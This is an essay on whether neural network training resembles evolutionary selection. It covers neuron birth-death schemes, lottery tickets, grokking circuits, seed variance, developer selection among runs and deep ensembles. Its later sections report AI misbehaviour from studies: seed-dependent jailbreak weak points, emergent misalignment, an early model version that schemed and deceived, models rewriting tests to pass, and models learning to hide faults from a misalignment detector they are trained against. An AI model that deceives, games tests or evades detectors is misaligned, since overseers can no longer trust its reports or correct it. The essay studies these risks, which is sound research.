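They could prove it for a simpler problem, in which each neuron's potential is fixed and doesn't depend on the other neurons. Gradient descent alone would leave some neurons stuck in local minima. Births and deaths alone eventually concentrate the neurons at the best point, but the average potential falls only as 1/t. With both, the decrease eventually becomes exponential, because births and deaths first move most of the neurons to the valley that contains the best point, and gradient descent then takes them quickly to the bottom.

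The paper's description of the global minimum as the only fixed point of the process holds only with full initial coverage. If all neurons are identical and sit where the potential is flat, none moves and none has an above-average potential, so nothing changes, however poor the network is. Duplication only copies existing neurons, so it can't supply a missing type.

Rotskoff and colleagues therefore tried a variant that also adds new neurons at random positions. Each starts with an output weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the network until training changes that weight. In population terms, this adds mutation or migration.

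The first test was to fit a curve made of three bell-shaped bumps, using neurons that each produce one bump. When the neurons started out well distributed, all methods succeeded, and births and deaths made training much faster. When the neurons all started bunched up on the left, neither plain gradient descent nor duplication got neurons to the right-hand side within the time allowed, but the variant with new random neurons did so quickly.

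In the second test, a network of 50 ReLU neurons learned to imitate one with 10. Births and deaths again sped up training, whether or not the algorithm also introduced new random neurons. Births and deaths added little computation, because SGD already calculates what the algorithm needs to estimate the potentials. Both tests are small and measure only how fast the network fits its target. Rotskoff and colleagues left open whether births and deaths affect how well a network handles new data.

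### Weights that grow in proportion to their size

Ordinary gradient training can produce something like births and deaths without copying. A weight's influence can grow at a rate proportional to its current size, as the number of organisms of one type does.

The simplest case is a weight w that is the square of another number, u, which is what training actually adjusts. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to u is 2u times its slope with respect to w. Gradient descent changes u at minus that rate, and w changes 2u times as fast as u. Therefore

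rate of change of w = −4w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

If several weights have this form, their shares of the total follow the replicator equation exactly, with −4 times the slope as the fitness.

Suppose three weights multiply copies of the same input and need to add up to 1. They start at 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Ordinary gradient descent adds the same amount to each, so they finish at 0.343, 0.333 and 0.323, and the initial differences hardly matter. If each weight is instead the square of a trained parameter, the nonzero weights grow by the same factor, and the three finish at 0.667, 0.333 and 0. The first stays twice as large as the second, and the third can't grow, just as a type with no members can't reproduce.

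A ReLU neuron behaves similarly because its output weight a multiplies its list of input weights w. Doubling all the input weights doubles the output. Akiyama and Suzuki (2021) use this in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* to split a neuron into a direction and a mass, where the mass is a times the length of w. A neuron with a = 2 and w = (3, 4) has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a mass of 10. Two neurons with that direction and a mass of 5 each would together produce exactly the same output.

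For a neuron with a positive output weight, gradient flow gives

rate of change of mass = −(a² + |w|²) × potential per unit of mass

up to a constant that depends on the step size. Wojtowytsch notes that the difference between a² and |w|² stays constant during training (with the neuron's bias counted as part of w). If a and the length of w start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + |w|² is exactly twice the mass. The neuron then grows or shrinks in proportion to its mass, at a rate that depends on its direction.

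Training therefore keeps the number of neurons fixed but not their mass. If we describe the network by how much mass points in each direction, ordinary training contains both parts of Rotskoff and colleagues' scheme. Neurons turn towards more useful directions, and useful directions gain mass in proportion to the mass they already have. Unlike in that scheme, the total mass isn't fixed, so one neuron can grow without another shrinking.

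The initial weights then act as standing variation: small differences in their size or direction can determine which neurons end up producing most of the output. E and colleagues trained a network of 30 neurons to reproduce the output of a single ReLU neuron from 200 examples. Later in training, most of the output weights shrank to very small values, while a few neurons remained active.

This did not happen with 2,000 neurons in the same experiment. The network behaved almost as though only its output weights could change, so it fitted the data through small contributions from many neurons. E and colleagues used a common scaling in which the output is a sum over neurons instead of an average. With that scaling, a very wide network can fit its data before any neuron has changed much, and there is little selection among the neurons.

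The comparison has two other limits. First, a neuron stays at zero only if its input and output weights are both zero. If only the output weight is zero, the neuron can start to grow, as Rotskoff and colleagues' new random neurons do. Second, the optimiser Adam rescales the step for each weight so that large and small gradients produce steps of similar length, which removes much of a large neuron's advantage.

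### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin applied a similar idea to whole subnetworks in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. To find these "winning tickets", they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and repeated the process.

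In small image-recognition networks, winning tickets often had less than a fifth of the original weights. When Frankle and Carbin gave these tickets new random starting values, the tickets learned more slowly and were less accurate, so the pattern of connections was not enough on its own. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential tickets. Their conjecture is close to the suggestion in the discussion of *Optimisation* that gradient descent selects among circuits already present in the random weights.

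Later work weakened this reading. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that the original starting values lost their advantage at a higher learning rate. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that in larger networks the method worked only if the weights were reset to their values from slightly after the start of training, so early training has to produce part of the ticket.

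A large network with random weights can contain subnetworks that work without any training of those weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, kept a large network's weights random and trained only the choice of which connections to keep. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the best subnetwork matched a smaller network with fully trained weights. This is a fairly pure case of selection from standing variation, but SGD normally changes the weights too, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training works this way.

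Counting subnetworks also overstates the size of the population. A network with only 1,000 weights has about 10^301 subnetworks, but most pairs have a large fraction of their weights in common. Training can't improve one without changing a huge number of others, so they aren't separate individuals the way bacteria are.

### Competition between circuits

In a few cases, researchers have watched one larger part of a network, or circuit, replace another. The clearest cases come from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that also works on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as a clock does at 12. They worked out the general method it eventually used, then measured how well the network did at each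 stage of training with only the parts that carry out this method, and without them.

The general method had been growing gradually while the network still failed on new examples. Accuracy on new examples rose sharply only near the end, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla saw a similar change on a task that depends on only a few of the input's digits. At first, a dense subnetwork that generalised poorly determined most of the output. A sparse subnetwork replaced it as a small group of neurons grew rapidly and the others slowly shrank.

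Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general circuit eventually replaces the memorising one because it produces the same output with smaller weights, so weight decay penalises it less. The memorising circuit comes first because it is quicker to learn.

The rule for squared weights shows how this could work. Suppose a memorising circuit of size w₁ contributes 0.5w₁ to the output, while a general circuit of size w₂ contributes w₂. The correct output is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and weight decay adds 0.01 times the total size. If r is the remaining error, the growth rates are

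memorising circuit: 4 × (0.5r − 0.01)

general circuit: 4 × (r − 0.01)

Suppose the memorising circuit starts at 0.01 and the general one at a billionth. By time 4, the memorising circuit has nearly fitted the answer. It stops growing when the error reaches 0.02, because the benefit of further growth then equals the decay. At that error, the general circuit still grows at a rate of 0.04. Its share of the output reaches half at about time 270, and it pushes the error towards 0.01, where the memorising circuit shrinks at a rate of 0.02.

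The two circuits compete for error as two species compete for the same food, and the one that can survive on less wins. Real circuits have many interacting weights, so this is only a simplified model of grokking, but it reproduces the long delay between fitting the data and one circuit taking over from the other.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of data, since memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed in experiments, that a network that had already learned the rule would return to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough set of examples.

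Circuits can also help each other. Language models often learn from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In small models, this ability sometimes appears during training and later disappears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning. This strategy relies on facts stored in the weights but still needs the right answer to appear in the prompt.

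The two strategies compete, because whichever reduces the loss leaves less for the other to reduce, but they also share parts of their circuits. In Singh and colleagues' main experiments, in-context learning couldn't emerge quickly by itself. It developed only because the slower hybrid strategy was developing at the same time, and the hybrid strategy later displaced it. Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this interaction and used it to find a training setup in which in-context learning lasted.

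### Rivals or teammates

None of these parts has a fitness of its own. E and colleagues point out that neurons in a two-layer network interact only through the function that the whole network computes. A neuron's potential measures how the network's loss would change if there were slightly more of that neuron. Even Rotskoff and colleagues' scheme copies a neuron because it helps the whole network. The neurons therefore resemble organs in one body more than competing organisms.

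Among organisms, a type can spread while lowering mean fitness, as the waste-eating bacteria did. By contrast, Mei and colleagues proved that the loss never rises in their mean-field flow of neurons. Individual SGD steps can raise it, because batches are random and steps have a finite length, but no neuron can keep growing while raising the network's loss.

The reason is that the pair terms in the loss, which measure how much two neurons duplicate each other, are symmetric. Neuron A duplicates B exactly as much as B duplicates A. Selection among versions of a gene raises mean fitness because of the same kind of symmetry. Circular rivalries, as in rock, paper, scissors, lack this symmetry, so they can't arise between neurons under gradient flow on a fixed loss.

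The objection is weaker against using the replicator equation, which describes how shares of a population change. Organs in a body don't usually take over one another's work, but neurons and circuits can substitute for each other, and the more useful ones can grow in proportion to their size. The equation describes this growth whatever the source of the fitness. It applies less well to circuits that share parts, such as the strategies Singh and colleagues describe, because there is no clear way to say how much of the network belongs to each.

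Gradient training already has a population of neurons. In the picture example, one set of weights can hold a mixture of 60% edge detector and 40% colour detector, though no single neuron can. A single trajectory can reach that mixture if the neurons can change their mass. But the whole network exists in only one version at a time, so training can't keep one arrangement of its parts while it tries another.

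## How much do runs with different random seeds differ, and who selects among them?

A training run produces one network. A developer can repeat the run with the same data, code and objective but a different seed, which is the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Ten runs with different seeds produce ten models. These models are replicates, like Lenski's twelve flasks of *E. coli*, and they don't compete until somebody compares them and decides which to keep, a decision that can matter only if the models differ.

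### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples similar to their training data. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best models did only modestly better than chance. The worst behaved as if one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. That shortcut works well enough on the training data that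 an ordinary test doesn't reveal it.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the models using word overlap and the ones using grammar lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape, so more training would probably not have turned one kind into the other. Because each run ends up in one valley, it takes more than one run to get both kinds of model.

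D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They claimed that underspecification is everywhere in modern machine learning and is a major reason why models perform poorly in use. They found evidence of it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

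Underspecification differs from having misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. If the ink really does predict cancer in the training data, every run should learn to use it, and repeating the run won't help. When a procedure is underspecified, some runs may learn the right rule, but the training loss doesn't distinguish them from the others, so someone has to find them with a different test.

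### Abilities that some runs never acquire

All 100 BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied the seed for pretraining, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average performance was mostly stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out as bad, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in their loss. Individual answers varied more. Agreement between two seeds was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

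Networks learn some abilities either fully or not at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on addition from 200 seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, separating the runs that had learned to add in general from those that had not.

They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last layer at random 80 times and continued training each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% on the exam because they didn't produce answers in the required format, while the other group scored 25% or more. The training losses of all the copies formed one smooth cluster, so a developer watching only the loss would not have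 known there were two groups.

Larger models vary less in this respect. The same experiment with 1.5 billion weights produced no failed group. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, checked when each model in the Pythia runs learned to continue a repeated sequence. Some small models never did, and the others learned it abruptly at very different times. At 160 and 410 million weights, the models learned it with all ten seeds. This skill is easy, though, so larger models could still differ on harder ones.

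### How much do seeds affect safety?

The most thorough comparison so far is Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. They took 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs for each, and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice. That made 150 models of a billion weights each. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the two agreed on which prompts worked, after correcting for noise in the sampled answers:

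| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training repeated | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Repeating a model's safety training hardly changes its weak points, but repeating its pretraining changes them almost as much as also switching to different data. Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. The weak points of these same-seed runs had a correlation of only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic are apparently enough to make a long run produce a different model, so recording the seed is not enough to reproduce a model.

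Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect on both seeds and three on only one. Those three also shifted toward misalignment on their other seed, but not by a statistically significant amount. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the shifts were 0.99 and 2.06 on a ten-point scale. Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds therefore comes from the cutoff for statistical significance.

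Other recent comparisons use only three seeds, which is too few to estimate a spread but enough to show that one run can mislead:

- *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model's style of response raised its stereotyped answers by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 percentage points.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) measures how much a model's actions depend on its written reasoning. With a reward for accuracy, the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign changed.
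- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), seeds mattered more than any change to the data or training recipe of a 35-billion-weight model. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that some human-like biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another, while scores on a general-knowledge exam varied somewhat less.

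Across these experiments, runs are mostly similar in what the training data and reward determine, such as loss, average accuracy and the language of the reasoning. They differ more in what training doesn't determine, including much of what safety researchers care about.

### What developers choose between

Developers do most of their choosing on small models, which take less compute to train, and rarely train ten full-size models to keep one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning wasn't feasible for a model that large, so the company built methods that behave predictably at different scales. These methods let it predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers use the small models to test candidate settings for the large run, then discard the small models' weights.

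Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, takes little enough compute that developers can repeat it on full-size models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, fine-tuned their models with several seeds, found that performance varied noticeably, and selected directly among the seeds by keeping the best single run at each model size.

A developer can also choose among checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a run saves along the way. Schreiber and Goldstein saved one every five steps and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by that checkpoint. In the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. They used the same benchmark to pick the checkpoint and to judge it, which probably makes the method look better than it is.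 Checkpoints also aren't independent candidates, because each one is trained from the one before, so picking an early checkpoint means going back along a single trajectory.

Stopping bad runs early would save compute, but they are hard to recognise in time. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify their two bad runs from statistics of the weights, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84% of the run) to predict them reliably.

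Developers sometimes describe a rejected candidate in a system card, the report they publish on a model's tests and risks. According to the card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The rejected version will have no users, but OpenAI reportedly kept its base model, the pretrained network it was built from, for further training. This was a weaker form of selection than deleting the model and starting again from different weights.

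### How good is the best of *n*?

If a property follows a bell curve across runs, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. The first few extra runs therefore help the most.

Choosing one run out of n also conveys at most log₂ n bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for 10 runs and 6.6 for 100, while a single batch of text can contain millions. Selection among finished models therefore can't specify much about the model, though it can pick out something the gradient missed.

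These figures assume that the developer can measure the property exactly. If the test score has a correlation of r with the property, the expected gain from picking the best of 10 shrinks from 1.5 standard deviations to r times 1.5. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows how small r can be. It fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task and estimated that the models' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. The top 15% of a bell curve average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, so perfect selection of the top 15% would have gained about 0.33 points. Selecting by validation score gained 0.09 points, because most of the top-scoring seeds had just been lucky with the validation questions.

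Selecting the best-scoring seed can backfire. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech-recognition models trained with different seeds differed by only 0.04 points in error rate on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. A developer who picked the seed that did best on the familiar recordings would have picked the one that did worst on the varied collection.

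Pope's more basic objection to splitting compute among many runs is that the best known way to turn a compute budget into ability is to train one big model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Small models are useful for tuning the process first, but Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final run.

The arithmetic supports Pope on average performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11%. The best of ten smaller runs could match this only if the standard deviation between seeds were about 7% of the loss, and stable pretraining runs don't vary nearly that much.

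The argument is weaker for properties the loss doesn't reveal. Suppose only one run in ten produces an honest model. A larger run may still have only a 10% chance of producing one, whereas ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one. A developer can also get most of the benefit of both a larger run and repeated runs by pretraining one large model and repeating only the post-training. This works for traits that vary at that stage, as Schreiber and Goldstein found for the strength of emergent misalignment. It would do little for the weak points Chang and colleagues measured, because those were nearly the same each time they repeated the safety training.

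### Screening out bad runs

Developers often want to avoid a bad model more than they want to find the best one. Suppose 20% of runs produce a model with a hidden fault. A test catches 70% of the faulty models but also wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. For 100 runs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Good | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

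Of the 78 models that pass, 6 are faulty, so screening cuts the risk from 20% to 7.7%. Finding a model that passes takes about 1.3 runs on average, and training more runs doesn't lower the risk further. A second test with the same accuracy would lower it to 2.7% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but it would add little if the same faulty models passed both.

Selecting among seeds helps only if some runs are good. If the training data or the reward makes every run faulty, a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will get one after about three attempts, but it will still be faulty. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case from underspecification.

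A developer could instead train models on the test's results. Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) warns that this can make the test unreliable. A model can score better by losing the fault or by hiding it, and training pushes towards both. If the developer uses the test only to check finished models, training has put no special pressure on the faulty ones to fool it.

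Suppose that training against the test fixes half the faulty runs but makes the other half pass 90% of the time. Of 100 runs, 10 are now faulty, and 9 of those pass, along with 81 of the 90 good ones. So 10% of the models that pass are faulty, compared with 7.7% from screening alone, even though training has halved the number of faulty models.

The two uses differ in degree. Keeping a model because it passed a test that 78% of models pass provides only log₂(1/0.78), or 0.36 bits, of information, which can do very little to shape a deception. But if a developer retrains hundreds of times and adjusts the method after each failure, the test gradually becomes a training signal too.

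Training against a detector sometimes works. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a model that wrote programs to pass tests but could also cheat, for instance by rewriting the tests. A strong penalty from a cheating detector cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. Screening finished models would have helped little if all the unpenalised ones cheated that much. MacDermott's argument is strongest when good runs are already common and a fault is easy to hide, while a penalty is more useful when almost every run goes bad. A developer with two independent detectors can train against one and keep the other for checking.

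### What one model generation passes to the next

Whether selection among models accumulates, as it does among organisms, depends on what the next model inherits.

If a developer pretrains the next model from scratch, selecting a lucky seed helps only the current model, because the old run's chance gains are lost. Chang and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that even reusing the same seed and data would not bring most of them back. The developer can still reuse the recipe, meaning the data, code, settings and tests, so selecting a better recipe can help every later model.

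A good recipe is easy to confuse with a lucky seed. Suppose recipes differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and seeds add luck with a standard deviation of 2. The recipe then accounts for only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance between single runs. If a developer tries ten recipes once each and keeps the winner, its score is on average 3.4 above the mean, but its recipe is only 0.7 better than the mean. Running each recipe four times and comparing the averages raises the winning recipe's expected advantage to 1.1. When seeds matter more than recipes, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, many apparent improvements to training methods may be luck that the next model won't share.

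Developers reuse successful training recipes in later models. Chang and colleagues used the post-training recipe of OLMo 2, an open model, which builds on that of Tülu 3, so one successful procedure shaped 150 further models. A new model can also take its data from one predecessor, its architecture from a second and its reward from a third.

A model inherits much more through its weights. Models that share a pretraining run are so similar that a developer who keeps the base and repeats the post-training is working with a near-identical copy. So it matters that OpenAI reportedly kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. Faults that come from the base may return in the next version, whereas those from post-training may disappear.

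Models can also inherit from other models through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning, collected about 600,000 of its better reasoning samples, added about 200,000 other examples, and retrained the original base model on the combined set. DeepSeek did not carry the intermediate model's weights forward, but the examples passed on much of what that model had learned. DeepSeek also trained smaller models from other companies on the same examples, so these models inherited from the intermediate model too.

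Training a model on an earlier model's answers resembles culture more than genetics, because the new model learns from what the earlier one learned during its own training. Pope likewise compares human culture to distillation. A developer can also filter what gets passed on by saving millions of the earlier model's answers, discarding the bad ones and training the new model on the rest.

The filter may miss some traits, though. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. A developer who selects outputs for quality can therefore pass on other traits by accident, at least between models that share a base model.

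### Are developers like breeders?

In 2026, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that AI training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. People who bred dogs from wolves chose the animals' environment and which behaviour counted as success, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs mostly turned out friendly to people. The critic thinks gradient training should do better still, because it lets developers adjust every weight deliberately instead of waiting for a useful mutation, and teach a model complicated human concepts that no breeder could put into a genome.

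Training resembles breeding in that somebody chooses the goal, unlike in natural selection. The comparison doesn't describe what happens within a training run, because nothing reproduces there, as the critic partly acknowledges by listing the advantages of gradients. It fits much better when developers choose between runs and between generations of models, though in making those choices they are in a weaker position than dog breeders.

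Breeders predict the improvement in each generation by multiplying the chosen parents' advantage over the average by the heritable share of the variation between animals. If each parent is the best of ten and 30% of the variation is heritable, the next generation improves by about 0.46 standard deviations. Ten generations could add 4.6, as long as enough variation remains. Large models have gone through few generations, with few full-size candidates in each, and almost none of the advantage from a lucky pretraining seed is inherited unless developers keep the weights. Most of the improvement between generations therefore has to come from deliberate changes to the training recipe and from more compute.

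A developer who chooses the reward doesn't choose how the model earns it. This limits the critic's most hopeful claim, that developers have complete control over what they reward and so could reward better behaviour than humans show. Without the penalty, most of the passing solutions in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were cheats. That reward was a poor one, since a model could earn it by tampering with the tests, but McCoy and colleagues' 100 models had correct answers to learn from and still arrived at different rules. A developer who trains only one model has no others to compare it with, whereas a breeder would see how each animal behaves before deciding which to keep.

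## Is an ensemble of models a population?

A deep ensemble keeps several models trained from different seeds, instead of choosing one, and averages their predictions. The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains five networks separately on the same data and weights their predictions equally.

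### Why averaging helps

Suppose three classifiers each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. A majority vote is right in both cases, for a total of 89.6%, because two correct classifiers outvote one that is wrong.

Voting helps less when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and it doesn't help at all when their mistakes are identical. Suppose all three get the hardest 10% of questions wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent. To score 80% overall, each must get 88.9% of the remaining questions right. The vote then gets 96.6% of those right, or 86.9% of all questions. Adding more classifiers that miss the same 10% could never raise the vote's accuracy above 90%.

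The same principle applies to averaging probabilities. Suppose one network looks at a photo of a cat and gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", while another gives 50% to each. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities, so the networks score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. Their averaged prediction, 70% cat, scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of the two predictions, summed over both classes. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this equality always holds for the Brier score. However, the improvement is relative to the networks' average score, and the first network alone did better than the ensemble on this photo.

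### How much do the members disagree?

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different seeds with networks taken from a single training run, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The weights of networks from different seeds were almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more than those of networks from one run.

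The difference was also large on photos of house numbers, which the networks had never seen in training. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all networks give the same probabilities:

| Where the networks came from | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Points along one run | 0.153 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
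| Bell curves fitted to one run's recent weights | 0.034 to 0.087 |

Moving a long way through weight space therefore doesn't guarantee a very different function.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues argue that a larger network can replace an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image-recognition networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. The ensemble and the wider network mostly improved the same predictions. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 on each image had a correlation of 0.81 on the usual test set and 0.76 on a newly collected one, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of the same quality.

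They also found that ensembles do no better on unfamiliar images than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar ones. They still consider ensembling a simple and reliable way to improve a given network.

Some theory supports this view. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that, for a simple kind of model with fixed random features, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The proof requires each member to have more features than there are training examples.

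Language models give a different result when data is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied training on only 200 million tokens of text with no limit on computation. With carefully tuned weight decay, a larger single model always had a lower loss, but the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. An ensemble of 300-million-weight models levelled off at 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. Tuning the members for use in an ensemble lowered the limit to 3.27. The best members trained for longer with less weight decay, so each one overfitted more than the best single model.

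These limits are extrapolations, but Kim and colleagues estimate that the single-model limit varies by at most 0.02 between seeds, much less than the gap. They suggest that each run learns only some of the useful patterns in the data, while an ensemble combines patterns from several runs.

They then trained a single 300-million-weight model on the output of an eight-member ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best ordinary model of that size, and its loss was below 3.43. One set of weights can therefore hold most of what the ensemble learned, even though an ordinary training run didn't find such weights. Some of this gain may not come from having eight teachers, because training a model on the output of one model of the same size also lowered the loss.

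*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) estimates how much computation must be available before adding a second ensemble member is worthwhile. For 100 million training tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, thousands of times what developers would use under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. A third member becomes worthwhile at about 3.4 times that threshold.

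When data is plentiful, one larger model usually still outperforms an ensemble. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles with single models of the same total size or training compute. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

They explain this by dividing the avoidable part of the loss into disagreement between members, which averaging removes, and errors that the members share, which it can't remove. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that making each member ten times larger cuts disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%, so disagreement becomes a larger share of the remaining avoidable loss. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually overtake single models, but this prediction concerns models larger than those tested.

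### Does a population of networks split up?

In the argument over Sourbut's proof, Nostalgebraist expected a population of networks covering even a tiny region of the loss landscape to split quickly into separate tendrils, like dye spreading in water. The population would then look like an ensemble of gradient descent runs instead of a single run. Sourbut replied that speciation is a fascinating subject but pretty irrelevant to the analogy.

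A model with one weight shows how a population could split. Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)²/4, which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and has a local maximum between them at w = 0. Two copies of the model start close together, at 0.001 and −0.001. Gradient descent moves them apart, and after 10 units of time they are at 0.999 and −0.999. Each now has almost no loss, but the average of their weights is 0, where the loss is 0.25. In a real network, the maximum would often be a saddle point instead, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

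Researchers look for such splits by blending the weights of two trained networks in different proportions. If the loss doesn't rise along the way, the networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers say they are in the same basin.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at different points in training and finished training them with different data orders. When they made the copies at the very start, blending the trained copies' weights produced a network no better than random guessing in all but the smallest network tested. ResNet-20, a small image network, needed 3% of its training before its copies stayed in the same basin, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%.

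In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about tiny regions more directly. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order and changed one copy slightly. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies into different basins. After 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect. Reordering the neurons to make the copies match didn't remove the loss barrier between them, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

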